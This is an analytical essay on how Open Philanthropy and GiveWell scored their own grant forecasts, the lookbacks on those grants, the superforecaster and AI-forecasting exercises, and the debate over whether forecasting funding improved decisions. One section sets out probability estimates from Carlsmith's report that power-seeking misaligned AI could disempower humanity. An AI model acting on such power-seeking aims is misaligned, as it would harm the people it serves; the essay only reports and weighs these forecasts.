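Some staff doubted that the exercise was valuable. Prieto reported two complaints: that the predictions had little connection with decisions, and that the questions easiest to score rigorously were often not the most relevant. He said he had nothing interesting to offer on the second. On the first, he was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. If accuracy scores affected careers or budgets, investigators could easily game them, because they chose and marked their own questions. He wondered whether they should spend less time on individual grants and more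 on broad questions of strategy.

### GiveWell's forecasts and lookbacks

GiveWell wrote in 2017 that it was also recording numerical forecasts but was "still deciding" how often and how thoroughly to revisit them. It checked individual forecasts over the following years, first examined them as a group in 2023, and published the results in *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). Researchers had made 660 forecasts about grants between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had resolved.

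GiveWell's forecasts showed a pattern similar to Open Philanthropy's. Events it thought unlikely happened slightly more often than predicted, and events it thought likely happened slightly less often. For example, its forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of them came true. GiveWell called its score reasonable but didn't report a Brier score, so nobody can compare the two funders' resolution.

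GiveWell also found that its researchers and grantees were often too optimistic about timelines, including the timing of GiveWell's own work. In January 2022 it granted about $65 million to the nonprofit Evidence Action for chlorine dispensers at rural water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. Researchers gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 their best estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness would be at least six to eight times that of giving people cash. GiveWell had not made a new estimate by then because it did not have enough new data, and it left the forecast open.

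GiveWell settled that forecast in a "lookback", its name for a review that compares a past grant with what staff had expected. The *Lookback* on the dispensers, published in September 2025, lists 13 forecasts. Seven of them (54%) came true, compared with an average confidence of 65%. The cost-effectiveness forecast, which now had a deadline of October 2024, was among the six that did not come true.

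GiveWell called the forecasts "reasonably well calibrated" and slightly over-optimistic. With only 13 forecasts, the over-optimism could easily be bad luck. But their Brier score works out at 0.28, worse than always saying 50%. Five of the seven forecasts made at 60% came true, but only two of the six made at 70% or 75% did. Three of the failures were about how soon GiveWell would fund an expansion of the programme, so they were nearly the same mistake.

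The forecasts were most accurate on Evidence Action's monitoring data, where six of seven came true. Researchers had predicted, for instance, that the share of people using the dispensers in new areas would be within 10% of the share in existing areas. They scored this as true but noted that they now thought the usage figures were too high, at least in Kenya. GiveWell then provisionally estimated that about 20% fewer people were using the dispensers than it had expected.

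GiveWell commissioned an independent survey in Uganda and Malawi, which showed that the real shortfall was much larger. It found only about a third as many users as previously estimated, or roughly 2 million people instead of 5 million. In GiveWell's *Following the Data on Dispensers for Safe Water* (2026), staff attributed the difference to several monitoring errors. For example, Evidence Action's own employees had judged chlorine levels by matching colours on a wheel, which is subjective. GiveWell did not renew the funding.

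So staff could correctly forecast what the monitoring would report and still be wrong about how many people the programme was helping, because the grantee supplied the measurement used to score the forecast. GiveWell has included external surveys in all of its recent safe water grants, which addresses this weakness.

Other lookbacks also found large errors, in both directions. According to GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), a $17 million grant for vaccination incentives in Nigeria averted about 7,900 deaths, compared with the 4,300 expected, mainly because the cost per child was half what staff had assumed. A grant for vitamin A supplements, also in Nigeria, averted about 450 deaths in its first two years of spending, compared with the 2,200 expected. The later figures are also estimates, since nobody can count the deaths a grant prevented, and they can be wrong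 too. Twelve days after publishing the review, GiveWell found a mistake that had roughly halved its estimate of the vaccination programme's impact.

Lookbacks take far more work than marking a forecast true or false, but they cover what the funder most wants to know. They can also show which surprises staff should have foreseen. In GiveWell's 2026 webinar *Looking Back to Give Better*, the researcher Adam Salisbury contrasted a grant delayed by the COVID-19 pandemic with one delayed by a presidential election in Kenya, which he thought staff should have seen coming.

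GiveWell said in 2024 that it would repeat its review of forecasts every year. Tereick (2024) wrote in *New Grantmaking Program* that Open Philanthropy's forecasting team would "occasionally publish insights" like Prieto's report. Neither funder appears to have published overall accuracy figures for its predictions since then. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make probabilistic predictions, but its public record stops in March 2022. At that point 1,448 predictions were not yet due, and most of them will have come due since.

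## How far did the practices spread, and did they change decisions?

In 2016, Muehlhauser planned to try sessions in which a "forecast facilitator" would help staff make predictions about their own work. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published anything about whether those sessions took place or how they went. It later paid outside forecasters, which the post had not proposed. It gave Good Judgment a $75,500 contract in March 2020 for public forecasts about COVID-19, and a $150,000 contract in February 2023 for forecasts about bird flu (*Good Judgment Inc. — H5N1 Forecasts*).

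### Superforecasters review a report on AI risk

A larger contract, for $231,000, paid superforecasters to review the work of Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith had estimated a 5% chance that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power against human wishes would cause a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently curtails its potential. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, explains that the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. Open Philanthropy took over after FTX collapsed.

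The superforecasters first read the report and answered a survey on their own. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their forecasts. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023. The result is the median of everyone's final forecasts. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true.

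| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the relevant kind of advanced AI by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They disempower all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
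| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters put the overall risk at 1%, and Carlsmith put it at 5%. Compared with Carlsmith, they considered dangerous AI more likely to arrive and harder to align, but they were much more confident that people would contain the damage. The overall estimates alone would not have shown where they disagreed.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, yet multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2%. Medians from separate questions need not multiply out exactly, but a fivefold gap suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on how the question is asked. In a separate set of questions, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

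Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust them on long-range questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does. He also thought the last premise was largely an ethical question, on which a forecasting record carries little authority. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI, commented on Tereick's 2024 announcement of the forecasting programme that the result "wasn't that useful", though better reviews might make such an exercise worthwhile. Carlsmith mentions no grant that changed because of the exercise.

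### GiveWell buys forecasts of US aid

GiveWell's use of superforecasters was more closely tied to a decision. In March 2025, as the US government was cutting foreign aid, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment $144,000 for forecasts on six questions (GiveWell 2025). GiveWell paid half, $72,000, according to the copy of its contract page in Longterm Wiki's *Good Judgment Inc. Forecasts on US Foreign Aid Funding*. GiveWell thought that deep cuts might lead it to raise its bar for funding, because a larger number of highly cost-effective projects would be short of money.

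It also asked other people, and tried the AI model Claude, which it supplied with notes from staff conversations.

| Source of forecast | US health aid in fiscal 2026, as a share of 2024 | Global Fund pledges, as a share of the amount requested |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 52% | 83% |
| Outside experts | 52% | 59% |
| GiveWell staff | 36% | 66% |
| Metaculus users | 71% | 79% |
| Claude | 68% | 82% |

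The 25 superforecasters gave the same central estimate for US health aid as the nine experts who answered. The superforecasters' rough 80% interval ran from 18% to 73%. They were far more optimistic than the experts about the Global Fund, which pays for work against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria.

GiveWell put little weight on any single number and concluded mainly that large cuts were plausible. Even so, its *Response to Foreign Aid Cuts* cited the forecast of a 50% cut when explaining why GiveWell was stepping up its search for projects to fund. The superforecasters may not have changed what GiveWell did, however, because the government had already frozen payments and ended projects, and the experts GiveWell consulted would have given it the same headline figure.

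In 2024 GiveWell also began sharing some of its own predictions with outsiders by posting questions about its grants and research on Metaculus. It offered $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments and later reported that commenters had provided kinds of information it had not seen before. This is close to the outside benchmark that Tetlock suggested to Open Philanthropy in 2016.

GiveWell also attaches probabilities to its grants, and is the clearest example besides Open Philanthropy among funders in effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has a staff guide to forecasting, but the guide is about its research and isn't evidence that Founders Pledge attaches probabilities to grants.

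### Forecasting AI

Open Philanthropy's AI grants depend on forecasts that look much further ahead than a grantee's next milestone, such as Karnofsky's 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence that anyone can forecast accurately ten or more years ahead. He examined earlier studies of old forecasts and commissioned a new study, but could learn little from any of them.

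Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Others were precise enough, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple alternative to compare their forecasts with, such as a continuation of the existing trend. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known exercises had checked the results. His study therefore leaves open whether long-range forecasting works.

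The same year, Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money and time horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023) analysed them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. He used a score that is zero for a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the permitted range, and higher for one who puts probability near the true value. Metaculus's combined forecast averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 on all the site's questions of this numerical type. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread.

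Overall, the forecasts leaned towards neither fast nor slow progress, because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto warned that some questions had little to do with AI progress. The computing questions, for example, were largely about supercomputers that run scientific simulations. Most questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

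In the discussion of Tereick's announcement, Lifland, who had taken part in the tournament, recalled that it attracted few forecasters and guessed that it had improved almost no important decisions.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, has since run larger studies, including a panel that asks experts about AI repeatedly over several years. FRI's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, described the results in a reply to Marcus Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). He was "underwhelmed" by the forecasts of AI capabilities from typical experts and superforecasters, because they often underestimated progress on benchmarks. There were exceptions, such as studies of how much AI helps people perform a task. He thought the evidence was less clear on AI's adoption, social effects and risks.

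Benchmark scores provide little evidence about whether the superforecasters were also wrong to put Carlsmith's catastrophe at 1%. They had given advanced AI a better chance of arriving by 2070 than Carlsmith did, and disagreed with him about how much harm it would do.

AI models now make forecasts too. FRI runs ForecastBench, which tests them on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In October 2025 superforecasters still led, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, but many models had outperformed the median member of the public. From its trend line, FRI projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Metaculus found that its professional forecasters beat the best AI systems in each of four quarterly contests up to mid-2025 and were still ahead of individual systems in May 2026. From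 its own trend line, it projected that AI would catch up in June 2027. Stronger models have come out since May, so the gap may already have closed.

Confidentiality makes it hard to involve outsiders in grant predictions, and cheap AI forecasts could also help with this problem. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and to let users supply confidential documents. A funder could then get a second opinion on every prediction in a grant write-up, though it would still have to decide which questions to ask.

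### A programme opens and closes

Muehlhauser's AI governance team handled Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants until forecasting became its own programme. Tereick, who had arrived in August 2023 to lead the work, announced the change on 19 February 2024. He and Prieto were the programme's two full-time staff. They wanted decision-makers to use forecasting more, and to fund forecasts that could plausibly affect their decisions.

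Readers of the announcement asked for evidence that forecasting affected decisions. Tereick conceded that judgmental forecasting had been less successful than people might have expected ten years earlier. He still thought the basic case was sound, since more accurate information should lead to better decisions. He suggested that nobody may have paid to work out how to use forecasts well because others would benefit for free. He pointed out that forecasting had accounted for only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending.

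The programme lasted a little over two years. Its last call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, offered $8–10 million for AI tools that would improve forecasting and reasoning. Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer proposals than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March.

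Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published its reasons for the closure. It still makes what it calls "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as its AI fund, and still describes grant predictions as part of its staff's work. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* lists forecasting among the fields that the new fund will support, so some money may also come from there.

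### Did the money improve any decisions?

Abramovitch published his attack after the closure, so it cannot have caused the closure. He had once been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and had also made money on real-money markets. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated* he put effective altruist spending on forecasting at "near $100M" and argued that so much money should have produced visible results by now. Supporters of other causes can point to hens out of cages and lives saved by malaria nets, but he could find no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something that mattered. He suspected that forecasting kept its funding because people in the movement enjoy it as a game in which they get to be right when others are wrong.

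The total is uncertain. Abramovitch had listed the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, as receiving millions. The centre replied that it had not and that most of its income came from clients, and he accepted the correction. Another commenter thought that spending from funds for AI and the long-term future came to perhaps $10 million a year, and only if one counted projects quite unlike forecasting platforms, such as METR, which tests AI models. On this view, the comparison with malaria nets is an objection to any spending on the long-term future.

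Rosenberg agreed with many of the criticisms but thought forecasting had achieved more than Abramovitch allowed. His most checkable example is Coefficient Giving's decision to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks. In an FRI tournament on existential risk, forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. Rosenberg says Coefficient Giving told FRI that these findings played a part in its decision, and that its public call for proposals cites the tournament.

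That links a forecast to a funding decision, but it doesn't show that the decision was good or that Coefficient Giving would have decided differently without the tournament. Much of the value also seems to have come from finding out what people disagreed about, rather than from accurate probabilities.

Rosenberg's other examples are harder to assess. He wrote that FRI had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but he could not share many of the details. He also cited mentions of FRI's work in major reports and newspapers, which are evidence that the work received attention. He declared his interest as FRI's chief executive and admitted "genuine uncertainty" about whether forecasting research would have enough impact in future. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and other research organisations, whose effects are also diffuse.

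Abramovitch answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume that they overrate it. Another critic objected that influencing a policy is not the same as improving it. A commenter similarly said that the Swift Centre's work for leading AI companies felt "likely net negative", but admitted not having enough information to know. Rosenberg responded that FRI shows the confidential cases to its funders and lets them judge. This is reasonable for a funder, but it leaves everyone else with little evidence.

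A Founders Pledge employee, speaking personally, thought forecasting had more prestige than the evidence justified, but that too little time had passed to call it a failure. He had investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, and almost everyone he interviewed valued the numbers less than the process, which made people ask a clear question, break it down and bring their disagreements into the open. He doubted that further gains in precision were worth pursuing, because no important institution would act differently on 65% than on 63%.

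A researcher who collects forecasts of experimental results gave the thread's clearest example of practical use. She uses the forecasts to decide how many participants a study needs, and says she would no longer run an experiment without them. She was also planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, a kind of evidence both sides lack.

### Scoring a funder's own predictions

None of this settles whether a funder should score its own predictions. Abramovitch criticised grants to platforms, tournaments and research groups. A funder could accept his whole argument and still ask its grant investigators for predictions, since writing down five probabilities takes a few minutes. Coefficient Giving has done something similar by closing the fund and keeping the predictions. Even if FRI's advice did improve an AI company's safety policy, that would be no reason to think that predictions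 about grantees' hiring improve grants.

There is also little evidence that internal predictions have changed decisions. Prieto (2022) hoped they would help Open Philanthropy make better decisions, but some of his colleagues thought the predictions had little connection with decisions. In his slides, Prieto added that good foresight does not guarantee good decisions, partly because an event's probability is unrelated to its importance. Neither Open Philanthropy nor GiveWell appears to have published a case in which a recorded prediction led it to approve, refuse or resize a grant.

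A prediction can change a decision only if it moves an estimate past the point where the funder would choose differently. In the Rikers Island case, avoiding one person-year of jail cost $300 at a 20% chance of success and $600 at 10%. If Open Philanthropy had been willing to pay up to $450, the grant would have been worth making at any chance above about 13%. A better forecast that lowered the estimate to 16% would not have changed the decision, but one that lowered it to 10% would have stopped the grant.

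Investigators could write down that point beside each important prediction before they settle on a probability. The funder would then know which predictions deserved more than a few minutes' thought. It could also ask someone else to forecast those predictions independently, and count how often the second forecast fell on the other side of the point from the first.
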